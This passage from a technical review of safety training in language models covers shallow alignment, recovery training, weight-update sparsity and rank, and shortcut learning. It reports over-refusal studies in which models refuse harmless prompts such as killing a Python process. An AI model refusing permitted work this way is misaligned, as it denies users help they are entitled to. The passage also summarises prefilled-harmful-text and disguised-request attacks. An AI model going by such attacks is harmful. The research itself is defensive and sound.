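That bound is uninformative in practice, because $\|A\|_F$ can't exceed 1/2 for any text. (If $s_k$ is the sum of the $k$-th powers of the probabilities, then $\|A\|_F^2 = s_2 - 2s_3 + s_2^2$. Since $s_3 \geq s_2^2$, this is at most $s_2 - s_2^2$, which never exceeds 1/4.) The bound adds information only when $\epsilon$ is below 1/8, meaning the base model gives every later token a probability above 87.5 percent. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements support only a "soft" version of the assumption, and that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings would do equally well.

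The gradient of the SFT loss with respect to the scores has a size between $1 - p$ and $\sqrt{2}(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct token. That is at least 0.99 for an opening token with a probability of 0.01, and between 0.5 and 0.71 for a later token with a probability of 0.5. Each later token therefore gets a gradient about half as large, and a long refusal has hundreds of them. This rough calculation supports the soft version in that an opening token gets a larger gradient than a later one, but it doesn't establish that early tokens dominate.

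We may not need the gradient argument for SFT. If the training data contains only refusals, the loss never includes a position inside a harmful answer, so it doesn't directly train the model to behave differently there. The argument is more useful for preference training, which includes harmful answers as the worse reply in each pair. Training lowers the probability of the tokens in those answers, but has little effect on any token to which the base model already gives a probability near 1.

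*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) proposes a different cause. Early tokens are part of the context for all later predictions, so weights that affect them receive gradients from many terms of the loss. The gradients of later tokens are diluted as they pass through a longer context. This should happen with any text, whereas Lyu and colleagues' effect should disappear when the later tokens are hard to predict. Researchers could distinguish the two causes by training on replies that stay unpredictable to the end.

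### Recovery at other positions

Lyu and colleagues also argue that depth alone is not enough, because a harmful passage can arise anywhere in a reply, even after a long refusal, and the model will tend to continue it. They trained copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat in three ways and tested each with harmful passages of 25 to 100 tokens, placed either at the start of the reply or partway through a refusal.

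| Further training | Harmful replies, passage at the start | Harmful replies, passage within a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75.3–84.3% | 76.6–85.8% |
| Recovery from the start, as in Qi and colleagues | 3.8–20.9% | 18.4–34.3% |
| Recovery from random points in a refusal | 6.5–21.2% | 2.7–5.9% |

The copy trained on more plain refusals still went wrong about four times out of five, so more data of the usual kind didn't extend the effect of safety training beyond the first few tokens. Recovery training at the start of a reply carried over only partly to passages later in the reply. Coverage of different positions in a reply therefore matters, as coverage of different types of situation did earlier. In Gemma-2-9b, training at random points did somewhat worse on passages at the start than the training designed for them.

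### Staged training

All these methods add new kinds of examples. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, got a deeper effect from the same examples in a different order. They started with versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B whose safety training had been removed, and trained them on pairs of safe and unsafe replies. To rank the pairs by difficulty, they had the model answer each request before this training and checked whether its answer was more similar to the safe reply or the unsafe one. They then trained in three stages, from easy pairs to hard ones, and gradually introduced harder pairs within each stage.

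Direct preference optimization normally keeps the reference model fixed throughout training, but in the staged version, the model at the end of each stage became the reference for the next.

Kumar and colleagues measured depth by how much training suppressed each token of an unsafe reply:

$$\delta(t) = \log \frac{p_{\text{before}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{after}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $p_{\text{before}}$ and $p_{\text{after}}$ are the probabilities the model gave the token before and after training. Across 200 unsafe replies, $\delta$ at positions 20 to 100 averaged 3.3 after standard training and 9.0 after staged training. With natural logarithms, 3.3 means that training made a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely, and 9.0 means about 8,000 times. So even standard preference training had a considerable effect well past the opening, which fits poorly with the idea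 that later positions stay close to the base model.

General drift may also explain part of the rise in suppression, since each new reference lets the model move further from its starting point. It can't explain all of it, because the gap in probability between safe and unsafe replies also grew to about 2.5 times what it was under standard training.

Staged training improved breadth as well as depth. On three public benchmarks whose requests differed clearly from the training data, the average rate of harmful replies fell from 23.5 to 9.9 percent. Kumar and colleagues emphasize that the largest gains were on kinds of harm that each made up under 5 percent of the training data, where the rate fell from 29.7 to 7.5 percent. On the common kinds it fell from 16.5 to 4.4 percent. The relative reductions were nearly the same, about 75 and 73 percent, so staged training didn't particularly favor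 the rare kinds. The experiment also can't show whether depth caused the improvement in breadth, because the new training order could have produced both.

### Harm signals deep in a response

A model could continue a harmful answer because its internal activations no longer reflect the harm, or because nothing prompts it to act on that information. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Any-Depth Alignment*. In a chat, a short marker signals the start of each assistant turn. They inserted this marker at various depths in harmful and harmless replies, and trained a linear classifier on the model's activations at the marker. The classifier distinguished harmful from harmless replies with over 99.5 percent accuracy in models from several families. Activations at the last ordinary token worked much less well.

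Balani and Panda's objection about easy comparisons applies here too, because hundreds of tokens of harmful text should be easy to recognize. But the marker also changed how models behaved. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, refused less than 25 percent of the time when a harmful answer was already 100 tokens long. When the researchers repeated the marker partway through the answer, it refused over 95 percent of the time, even at 500 tokens. No weights changed, so the model must already have had what it needed to refuse.

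This suggests that refusal depends partly on a cue that normally comes just once, before the first token. Extra depth from training seems to wear off. At 500 tokens, a Gemma-2 model with Qi and colleagues' recovery training refused between 47 and 61 percent of the time, depending on the benchmark, compared with at most 1.3 percent without it. (Zhang and colleagues counted a refusal only if certain phrases appeared within 50 tokens, so they would have missed a model that changed course later or in other words.)

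Models can also make such checks part of their normal output. In *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals* (Li and Kim, 2025), the model reassesses the request and its reply so far whenever necessary, which adds less than 20 percent computational overhead.

### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they reply. Their first tokens are about what the user wants and seldom contain a refusal, so the original account can't apply to them exactly as stated. Safety training might instead act on the reasoning, on the point where the model reaches a conclusion, or on the first words of the answer.

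There is little direct evidence on reasoning models. Zhang and colleagues tested two, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and a small model from DeepSeek. Normally gpt-oss refused nearly every time, but with 25 tokens of a harmful answer in place, it refused less than 10 percent of the time. In the DeepSeek model, repeating the marker restored refusals less reliably, although the classifier still detected the harm almost perfectly. These tests started partway through an answer, so they don't measure how well a model does when it reasons from the request to a reply.

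In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to start each turn with a short assessment of the user's intent, then state a decision to comply or refuse, and only then reply. The simpler version used reinforcement learning to reward the model for a correct decision, as long as some reply followed.

Ma and colleagues compared the models before and after this training at each token position. The divergence was spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. The decision largely determined the reply. When the researchers set it to "refuse", the reply was safe every time, even before training, much as base models became safe when they were given a refusal to continue. Removing the decision step did more damage than removing the assessment, so the decision seems to matter more in this design.

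On five benchmarks of harmful conversations, the average share of safe replies rose from 59.9 to 90.4 percent for Llama and from 46.1 to 93.4 percent for Qwen. Safety improved on all three benchmarks that used persuasion methods absent from training. The models also refused more harmless requests, with refusals on one test rising from 10.0 to 20.4 percent for Llama and from 7.2 to 26.4 percent for Qwen.

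Training made these models safer in new kinds of conversation, even though its effect faded soon after the decision. Evidently, training can generalize more broadly without its effect lasting through the whole reply. But the assessments were short and followed a fixed format, so the result may not hold for models that reason freely for thousands of tokens.

### Depth and new situations

When a model fails in a new situation, we can split the failure into two parts:

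$$P(\text{harmful} \mid x) \approx P(\text{starts to comply} \mid x) \times P(\text{carries on} \mid x, \text{start})$$

Shallow alignment concerns the second factor, which is high because little in the training teaches a model to stop. The claim about breadth concerns how much the first factor rises when the request $x$ is unlike those in training. When Qwen2.5-7B complies with a harmful request in Swahili, it generates the compliant opening itself. Safety training has its strongest effect at that position, so lack of depth can't explain the opening.

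Deeper safety training could still limit the damage. Qwen2.5-7B refused 28.8 percent of harmful requests in low-resource languages, so it started to comply with about 71 percent. If recovery training left only a 5 percent chance that the model would continue complying, fewer than 4 percent of the requests would end in a harmful reply. This assumes that recovery works as well in Swahili as in English, which is again a question of breadth. In Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, Prateek Mittal, one of Qi's co-authors, calls deeper alignment necessary but not sufficient.

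The two factors are harder to separate when a new situation removes the usual opening, for example when the output starts with a tool call. Researchers could test whether the missing opening is the problem by giving the same tools to a model with recovery training and to one without it. If it is, the model with recovery training should refuse much more often. The missing opening probably isn't the whole problem, because just listing tools lowered refusals in Rodríguez and colleagues' experiment, even when the prompt asked for an answer in words.

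## Small, sparse and low-rank weight changes

Post-training often changes a model's weights only slightly, but even a tiny change can affect every input the model receives. Small weight changes therefore don't establish the fourth explanation, which is that post-training changes behavior narrowly because it alters a small part of the network and leaves the rest as it was after pretraining. This explanation would account for a model that refuses to release patient records in chat but fetches them with a tool. Some of the evidence that the changes are small is also an artifact of how computers round numbers.

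### Three measures of a weight change

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices. Each matrix $W$ turns one list of activations, $x$, into another, $Wx$. If training changes $W$ to $W'$, the update is $\Delta W = W' - W$.

The size of an update is usually its Frobenius norm as a share of the original matrix's, $\|\Delta W\|_F / \|W\|_F$. Its sparsity is the share of weights that stay the same. If $\theta^0$ and $\theta^1$ are all $n$ weights before and after training, and $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the entries that aren't zero, then

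$$\text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\|\theta^1 - \theta^0\|_0}{n}$$

The rank of an update $\Delta W$ is the number of independent directions it uses. More precisely, it is the smallest number of terms $ba^T$ (a column of numbers times a row of numbers) that add up to $\Delta W$.

A weight update can be sparse without being low-rank, or low-rank without being sparse. For example, adding 0.01 to each diagonal entry of a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix changes only 0.1 percent of the entries, but the update has rank 1,000, the highest possible. Adding 0.01 to every entry is an update of rank one.

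### Updates from reinforcement learning and SFT

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after reinforcement learning, in which they included preference methods such as direct preference optimization. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5 and 96 percent of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86 percent of the weights were unchanged even after a long run of about 8,000 reinforcement learning steps.

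The changed weights were spread over nearly all the matrices, and the average rank of the updates was over 99 percent of the maximum. Like the diagonal example, these updates were therefore sparse but not low-rank. The researchers also repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models performed as well as the originals or better, and their weights were almost identical to the originals'.

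The choice of algorithm mattered less than the training data. SFT on a model's own successful answers left 69 to 91 percent of the weights unchanged, while preference training on replies unlike the model's own left only about 7 percent unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues explain that a model needs little adjustment to learn from text to which it already assigns high probability. If so, a sparse update mostly indicates that the model already assigned high probability to the replies. It doesn't indicate how many kinds of request the data covered, because a developer can collect a model's own replies to few or many kinds of request.

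### Sparsity and rounding

Many of the "unchanged" weights did change, but by too little to show up after rounding. Developers commonly store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two or three significant decimal digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) calculate in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that a change to a weight $w$ disappears if it is smaller than roughly $|w|/256$. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. At a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, the standard optimizer moves a weight by about 0.000003 per step, so the stored value changes only after some 26 steps in the same direction. Training software usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where these small changes can add up. In their experiments, about 99 percent of weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99 percent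 of the bfloat16 values did not change between steps.

*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) corrected the original measurements by Mukherjee and colleagues, who had treated two values as equal if they differed by at most 0.00001. In bfloat16, the gap between neighboring values grows with the size of the weight, so a fixed tolerance can overcount or undercount unchanged weights. Zhu and colleagues instead required the stored values to be identical. On a newer set of models, reinforcement learning still left more weights unchanged than SFT did, at 36 to 92 percent compared with 0.6 to 18.8 percent. However, most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate enough to push more changes past the rounding threshold.

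Storing the weights more precisely has the same effect. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their training with 32-bit weights and got models that performed identically, but the weight changes showed no sparsity. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that over 99.4 percent of the 32-bit weights of a 30-billion-parameter model changed in each of five reinforcement learning setups. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) likewise attributes the sparsity to near-zero updates combined with rounding.

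If the same training produces a sparse weight update in one number format and a dense update in another, and the two models perform equally well, then sparsity can't be what keeps the behavior narrow.

### Where the changes land

The visible changes aren't scattered at random, so rounding doesn't fully explain them. Zhu and colleagues examined five versions of one 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained with reinforcement learning using different data and algorithms. In the layer they report, among weights that changed in at least one of two runs, an average of 55 to 60 percent changed in both, depending on the matrix, compared with 37 to 47 percent expected by chance. The weights that contribute most to a matrix's strongest directions were less likely to change.

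One experiment tested whether the pretrained weights cause this pattern by rearranging the weights inside two layers of another model without changing its output. Overlap between runs then fell to chance in those layers and stayed high in the others. Pretraining therefore appears to influence where reinforcement learning makes its visible changes.

Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, two of whom also worked on the original sparsity paper, offer a reason why learning might concentrate in few weights. They measure how sensitive the model's own replies are to each weight $\theta_i$:

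$$F_i = E\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and the average is over a set of prompts and the model's replies to them. They prove that the average gradient for a weight is at most $s\sqrt{F_i}$, where $s$ depends on the training signal. A weight that has little effect on the model's replies therefore gets a small gradient under several training methods.

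They then trained only the 0.1 percent of weights with the highest $F_i$, chosen before training began. On a math benchmark, this gave 85 percent of the improvement they got from training every weight, and training the top 5 percent gave 99 percent. Random selections of the same size did much worse. Evidently a small set of weights can support most of the learning on a task. But $F_i$ is an average over one set of prompts, so we can't tell from a high value whether changing that weight would also alter replies to other kinds of prompt.

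### Rank and concentration

Nearly full rank sounds like the opposite of a small, targeted change, but it can describe an update in which a few directions dominate. Any update can be written as

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^T$$

where each term is a direction with strength $\sigma_i$, and the strongest comes first. Ordinary rank counts every direction with a strength above zero. Another measure, stable rank, is $\sum_i \sigma_i^2 / \sigma_1^2$. Suppose one direction has strength 10 and a hundred others have strength 1. The rank is 101, but the stable rank is $(100 + 100)/100 = 2$.

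*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) compared fine-tuning updates with random matrices of the same shape. In a small Qwen model fine-tuned on instructions, 97 percent of the update's possible directions had at least 1 percent of the top direction's strength, close to the 99.6 percent for random noise. But by stable rank, the update was 4.5 times more concentrated than noise.

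In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept only the strongest direction of each matrix's update from reinforcement learning and scaled it up to the size of the full update. These models averaged about 99 percent of the fully trained models' accuracy on reasoning tests. (This is a share of total accuracy, so the share of the improvement could be lower. If training raised accuracy from 60 to 80 percent, a score of 79.2 percent would be 99 percent of the accuracy but 96 percent of the gain.) The result didn't hold for SFT, whose updates were 10 to 100 times larger and depended on more directions.

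Altaf's controls show that these measures are poor indicators of behavior. In one experiment, Altaf trained a model on 10,000 pairs of better and worse replies, then repeated the training with the labels swapped in a random half of the pairs. On new pairs, the first model preferred the better reply 65 percent of the time and the second 51 percent, which is about chance. The two weight updates had the same size and nearly the same stable rank, even though only one model had learned the preferences.

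In a second experiment, the base Qwen3-0.6B model answered 59.5 percent of the GSM8K problems correctly, and the version its developers had post-trained answered 64.5 percent. Altaf replaced the post-training update with a random one that had the same strengths $\sigma_i$ in every matrix, and therefore the same size, rank and stable rank. Accuracy fell to 5.8 percent. An update's effect depends on which directions it uses, and its size and rank don't determine those directions.

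### Thirteen trained parameters

The most extreme small update so far comes from Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They started from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that freezes a matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + AB$$

If $A$ has $r$ columns and $B$ has $r$ rows, the update has rank at most $r$. Even with $r = 1$, this usually means training millions of numbers across a large model. Morris and colleagues cut the number much further with

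$$W' = W + U\Sigma\left(\sum_i v_i P_i\right)V^T$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the strongest directions of $W$, and each $P_i$ is a fixed random matrix. Training changes only the numbers $v_i$, which many layers can share. Thirteen of these numbers, at two bytes each, take up 26 bytes.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters, scored 76 percent on GSM8K before further training. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K raised its accuracy to 91 percent with 13 trained parameters and 95 percent with 120. SFT reached 83 and 84 percent with the same numbers of parameters, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

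The size of the GSM8K gain depends on the starting score. In a second set of experiments, Morris and colleagues used a baseline from earlier work that put the untrained model at 88.2 percent, so reaching 91.8 percent with 13 parameters was a gain of only 3.6 points. The gains were larger on harder tests. Across six math benchmarks, training 13 parameters (26 bytes) raised the average from 40.3 to 50.1 percent, about two-thirds of the improvement from training all the parameters, which reached 55.2 percent.

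They attribute the gap between the two methods to the information each gives the model. An example solution contains many details that don't affect whether the answer is right, and SFT trains the model to reproduce them all. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit per reply, but that bit indicates whether the reply succeeded. They also suggest that the model may already have the knowledge and need only a change of style, such as writing longer solutions. This would fit the short programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues found for the same benchmark.

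Before rounding, the 13 numbers can alter nearly every weight in the layers they adapt, because they pass through matrices with few zeros. The update is therefore not sparse, although it contains very little information and has a rank of at most two in each matrix.

The model trained on one collection of difficult problems but also improved on several other tests. These were all math tests, and Morris and colleagues caution that the result may not extend to other fields. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models, whose pretraining data may have included similar problems.

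### One rank-one update that reaches everything and one that doesn't

A small example shows why rank doesn't determine breadth. Adding a rank-one update $ba^T$ to a matrix changes its output to

$$(W + ba^T)x = Wx + b(a \cdot x)$$

For every input $x$, the update adds the same vector $b$, multiplied by $a \cdot x$, which measures how much of $x$ lies along $a$. If $x$ has no component along $a$, the update adds nothing.

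Suppose the activations have three components. The first is 1 for every input, the second is 1 only for harmful requests in chat, and the third is 1 only for harmful requests with tools. The output has two components, a score for complying and a score for refusing. Let $b = (0, 2)$, so the update can add 2 to the refusal score.

| Input | $x$ | Added to refusal score if $a = (1, 0, 0)$ | Added if $a = (0, 1, 0)$ |
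|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a cake recipe | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Chat request for patients' names | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Same request with a database tool | (1, 0, 1) | 2 | 0 |

As matrices, the two updates are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both changes alter one of the six entries by the same amount, and both have rank one. They are therefore equal in size, sparsity and rank, but the first affects every input and the second affects only one type of input.

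A developer wants neither, because the first also makes the model more likely to refuse the cake recipe. With $a = (0, 1, 1)$, the update still has rank one, and it raises the refusal score for both harmful requests without changing the recipe's.

In this example, the training data determines which $a$ the model ends up with. The gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ on one input is a column of numbers times $x^T$, so each training step adds a multiple of the input's own activations. Suppose that a step on a refusal adds $bx^T$, and that a step on a harmless request, where the model should answer, subtracts it with equal strength. One harmful chat request and one cake recipe then give

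$$b\big[(1, 1, 0) - (1, 0, 0)\big] = b\,(0, 1, 0)$$

which is the update that works only in chat. Adding one harmful request with tools and a second recipe gives

$$b\big[(1, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 1) - 2(1, 0, 0)\big] = b\,(0, 1, 1)$$

which works in both settings. The improvement comes from coverage, and the rank stays the same.

The result also depends on how the pretrained model represents the two settings. If harm had the same component in chat and with tools, the chat examples alone would have been enough. If the representations overlapped only partly, the update would generalize only in part. Aziz and colleagues found that harm scores were lower in low-resource languages. If the relevant component were 0.4 instead of 1 for a request in Swahili, the update would add 0.8 to the refusal score instead of 2, and the model might comply. This example only illustrates how such a failure could arise,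 because real models have many layers that interact in more complicated ways.

### Predicting breadth from the weights

Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether small weight changes have small side effects. They trained a simple network to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much it forgot about a second task, recognizing clothing. Three measures of the size of the weight change each accounted for between 34 and 58 percent of the variation in forgetting. The KL divergence between the network's outputs before and after training, measured on the digits, accounted for 96 percent. Some small weight changes caused forgetting, while some large ones caused none. The experiment shows that a small weight change can affect performance on other tasks, though it measured forgetting rather than whether a trained behavior carries over to new situations.

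Smaller weight updates don't always produce narrower behavior. Reinforcement learning usually changes the weights less than SFT does, but Morris and colleagues cite recent work that found it did better outside the training domain. This doesn't mean that small updates cause broad generalization, because the two methods differ in other ways, including whose replies the model learns from. The clearest examples of small updates with broad effects are rank-one adapters that produce broad misbehavior, which a later section covers.

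Researchers have also found that safety behavior can depend on relatively few parameters or directions, but this makes it fragile, not narrow.

So none of the three measures predicts breadth. A better measure would have to take the inputs into account. For example, one could record a layer's activations for the same harmful request in chat and with tools, and calculate

$$\frac{\|\Delta W x_{\text{tools}}\|}{\|\Delta W x_{\text{chat}}\|}$$

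In the three-component example, this ratio is 0 for $a = (0, 1, 0)$ and 1 for $a = (0, 1, 1)$. A ratio near zero in the layers responsible for refusal would suggest that safety training barely acts on requests with tools. A high ratio would be harder to interpret, because an update can act strongly on an input and still push the model toward the wrong response, as Altaf's random updates did.

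## Behavior tied to surface features of training prompts

In the three-component example, training on one refused chat request and one answered recipe produced an update that worked only in chat, because it strengthened refusal for whatever distinguished the first prompt from the second. In a real safety dataset, answering the refused prompts would harm someone, but these prompts also tend to differ from the answered ones in incidental ways, such as containing words like "steal", asking for instructions and being short chat messages. The fifth explanation is that models learn to refuse prompts with these incidental features. Such models would comply with harmful requests that lack the features and refuse harmless ones that have them.

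### Shortcuts and underspecification

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of one problem, shortcut learning. Shortcuts are easy to miss because they usually work on test data from the same source as the training data. If nearly all the cows in a set of photographs stand on grass, an image classifier could label them correctly by detecting grass, but it would then miss a cow on a beach. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) cites research by Beery and colleagues in which classifiers gave the same object different labels in different surroundings.

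If every training photograph of a cow shows grass and no other photograph does, a model can identify the cow photographs equally well by detecting cows or by detecting grass. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The same training procedure can produce many models that score equally well on familiar data but behave differently elsewhere. More photographs of cows on grass wouldn't help, because both methods would work on those too.

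### Two rules that agree on 980 of 1,000 prompts

Suppose a developer has 1,000 training prompts and wants the model to refuse the harmful ones. The table shows how many of each kind there are, with an example.

| | Contains an alarming word | No alarming word |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, so refuse | 490 ("How do I steal patients' records?") | 8 ("Send me the participant list with diagnoses") |
| Harmless, so answer | 12 ("How do I kill a Python process?") | 490 ("How do I bake a cake?") |

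The rule "refuse if the request would cause harm" is right on all 1,000 prompts, while "refuse if an alarming word appears" is right on 980 of them.

If we count only the choice between refusing and answering, a model that chooses at random has an average loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. A model that follows the harm rule with complete confidence has a loss of 0. A model that follows the word rule with 98 percent confidence, which matches the rule's accuracy, has a loss of

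$$-0.98 \ln 0.98 - 0.02 \ln 0.02 \approx 0.098$$

The word rule therefore removes 86 percent of the loss the model would have from guessing. In SFT, the remaining 0.098 per reply is also a small part of the total, because the loss covers every token of the reply. If a reply has 200 tokens and the loss on its wording averages 0.5 per token, the wording adds 100, about a thousand times as much. Enough training would still make the model fit the 20 prompts that favor the harm rule, but a large model could do that by memorizing them as exceptions to the word rule.

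Which rule the model picks up first depends on how strongly its activations represent each feature. Let $a$ be 1 if a prompt contains an alarming word and −1 if it doesn't, let $h$ be 1 or −1 for harmful or harmless, and let $c$ be the strength of the word feature relative to the harm feature. If the refusal score is a weighted sum of the two features and both weights start at zero, the first training step changes a prompt's score by

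$$\Delta s = \frac{\eta}{2}\left(0.96\,c^2 a + h\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and 0.96 is the share of prompts on which the rules agree minus the share on which they disagree. For the Python question, $a = 1$ and $h = -1$, so the change is positive when $c$ exceeds about 1.02. If the model represents alarming words 3 percent more strongly than harm, the first training step moves it toward refusing the Python question and complying with the politely worded request for diagnoses.

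Adding 10,000 prompts like the 980 would make this slightly worse, raising 0.96 to 0.996. Adding 100 prompts of each kind on which the rules disagree would lower it to 0.63, and the word feature would then have to be 26 percent stronger to win the first step. Adding 960 instead, so that every cell has 490, would lower it to zero, and alarming words would no longer predict the right response. The developer needs both kinds, because harmless prompts with alarming words teach the model not to refuse them but don't show it how to refuse a harmful request in calm language.

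### Harmless requests that models refuse

A model that follows something like the word rule would be likely to refuse harmless prompts that contain alarming words, a behavior researchers call over-refusal. Röttger and colleagues built *XSTest* (2023) to measure it, using 250 harmless prompts, such as the Python question, and 200 harmful ones with similar words. Several leading models of the time refused many of the harmless prompts. One configuration of Llama 2 wouldn't explain how to blow up a balloon, on the grounds that the question was "not meaningful". *XSTest* attributes the refusals to "lexical overfitting", or oversensitivity to particular words.

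Newer models do much better on over-refusal tests. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six commercial models in August 2026 and found that the older over-refusal tests were close to saturated. Some of the refusals that users see come from a separate classifier run by the provider rather than from the model, and Jordan logged these blocks separately.

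Jordan also found that refusals in these models depend on more than the topic. When 265 requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, were rewritten as requests to explain the same topic, the refusals stopped in 263 cases. If the rewriting had made no difference, about 29 would have avoided refusal by chance. This looks more like the harm rule, since an explanation is usually less dangerous than instructions. But a model could also have learned to respond to the words "explain" and "write", which are surface features too.

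Over-refusal remains common in some fields. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test on biological research, three models refused more than half of the prompts categorized as legitimate. Developers may want models to be extra cautious about biology, so refusals based on the topic may be partly intended.

### Which added examples separate the rules

The two-rule example implies that a few harmless examples resembling the harmful ones should help more than many unrelated ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by using GPT-4o to remove the harmful intent from harmful training prompts while keeping everything else. For example, instructions for breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became instructions for opening it and retrieving the documents legally.

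A version of Llama 3 with its safety training removed refused 3.6 percent of the harmless rewrites. After fine-tuning on the harmful originals paired with refusals, it refused all of the rewrites. When the fine-tuning data also included harmless examples, it refused 71.4 percent of the rewrites, and 45.4 percent of a set worded much less like the originals. The rewrites didn't contain the alarming words, so the model must have also associated refusal with ordinary parts of the prompts, such as the filing cabinet.

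Xue and colleagues then compared two sets of harmless training data for the same model, one with about 22,000 general instructions and the other with 248 examples matched to the harmful prompts.

| Percentage of prompts | Before fine-tuning | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless but alarming, refused | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Grade-school math, refused | 0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
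| Harmful, not refused | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

The matched examples prevented far more unnecessary refusals, at a small cost in safety. They didn't solve the problem, since the model still refused over half of the harmless but alarming prompts. A model that refuses nearly all math problems also suggests unusually heavy-handed training, so the gap might be smaller in a commercial recipe. (The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases.)

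Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, measured why refusal spreads to such prompts. Training a model to give response $y$ to prompt $x$ also changes the probability of $y$ for another prompt $x'$, roughly according to

$$\Delta P(y \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

where $K$ measures how similarly the two prompts affect the model's weights. In the two-rule example, $K$ is $c^2 a a' + h h'$, so a strong word feature makes the Python question similar to the question about stealing records. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. The two larger models refused over 90 percent of harmful prompts, but refusals of harmless prompts that sounded harmful also rose above 20 percent. $K$ between these two kinds of prompt was high throughout training and stayed fairly stable, so ordinary SFT did little to separate them. When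 the researchers first trained the models to represent the two kinds differently, the same safety training caused less over-refusal.

### Harmful requests that models accept

Open-weight models also make the opposite mistake, often complying with harmful requests that have been reworded to look harmless. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of disguising such requests and found that, on average, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 43.0 percent and Qwen-2.5-7B with 63.2 percent. Rewording may remove the cue that triggers a refusal, or it may hide the harm from the model. In the second case, the model's knowledge fails to generalize along with its behavior.

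To tell these apart, Zhao and colleagues looked for separate signals of harmfulness and refusal in three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations at the last token of the user's request, and again at the end of the full prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn. At each point, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused ($\mu_1$) and for harmless requests that it answered ($\mu_0$). They then scored other requests by which average their activations $v$ resembled more:

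$$s = \cos(v, \mu_1) - \cos(v, \mu_0)$$

The model's mistakes show what it represents at each point in the prompt. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model accepted mostly resembled other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused mostly resembled other harmless ones. At the end of the full prompt, they were instead grouped by whether the model accepted or refused them.

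Zhao and colleagues also changed the activations directly. They asked the models whether a harmless request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. Pushing the activations toward those of harmful requests flipped answers from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them toward refusal generally left the answer at "No", although the same change makes a model refuse ordinary requests. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

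However, the harm signal was often missing when a model failed to refuse. Zhao and colleagues classified a request as harmful if its harm score was positive. This method caught 93.9 percent of the harmful requests that Llama 2 had accepted, but only 59.3 percent for Llama 3 and 54.6 percent for Qwen2. For disguised requests, the rate ranged from 42 to 100 percent, depending on the model and the type of disguise. They note that zero may not be the best threshold. These results suggest that models sometimes represent a request as harmful and comply anyway, but in the two newer models a large minority of failures had no positive harm signal.

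### Follow-up studies in 2026

Later studies confirm, with exceptions, that the signals for harm and refusal are separate. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), refusal depended on a harm signal in two of four models, though the evidence for one of them was only correlational. A third model seemed to use broader moral content, and the fourth was unclear. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, pushing activations toward harm changed 23 percent of the model's judgments, but this result did not hold up with a better control. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a harm signal that is shared across several languages and nearly unrelated to the change that produces a refusal.

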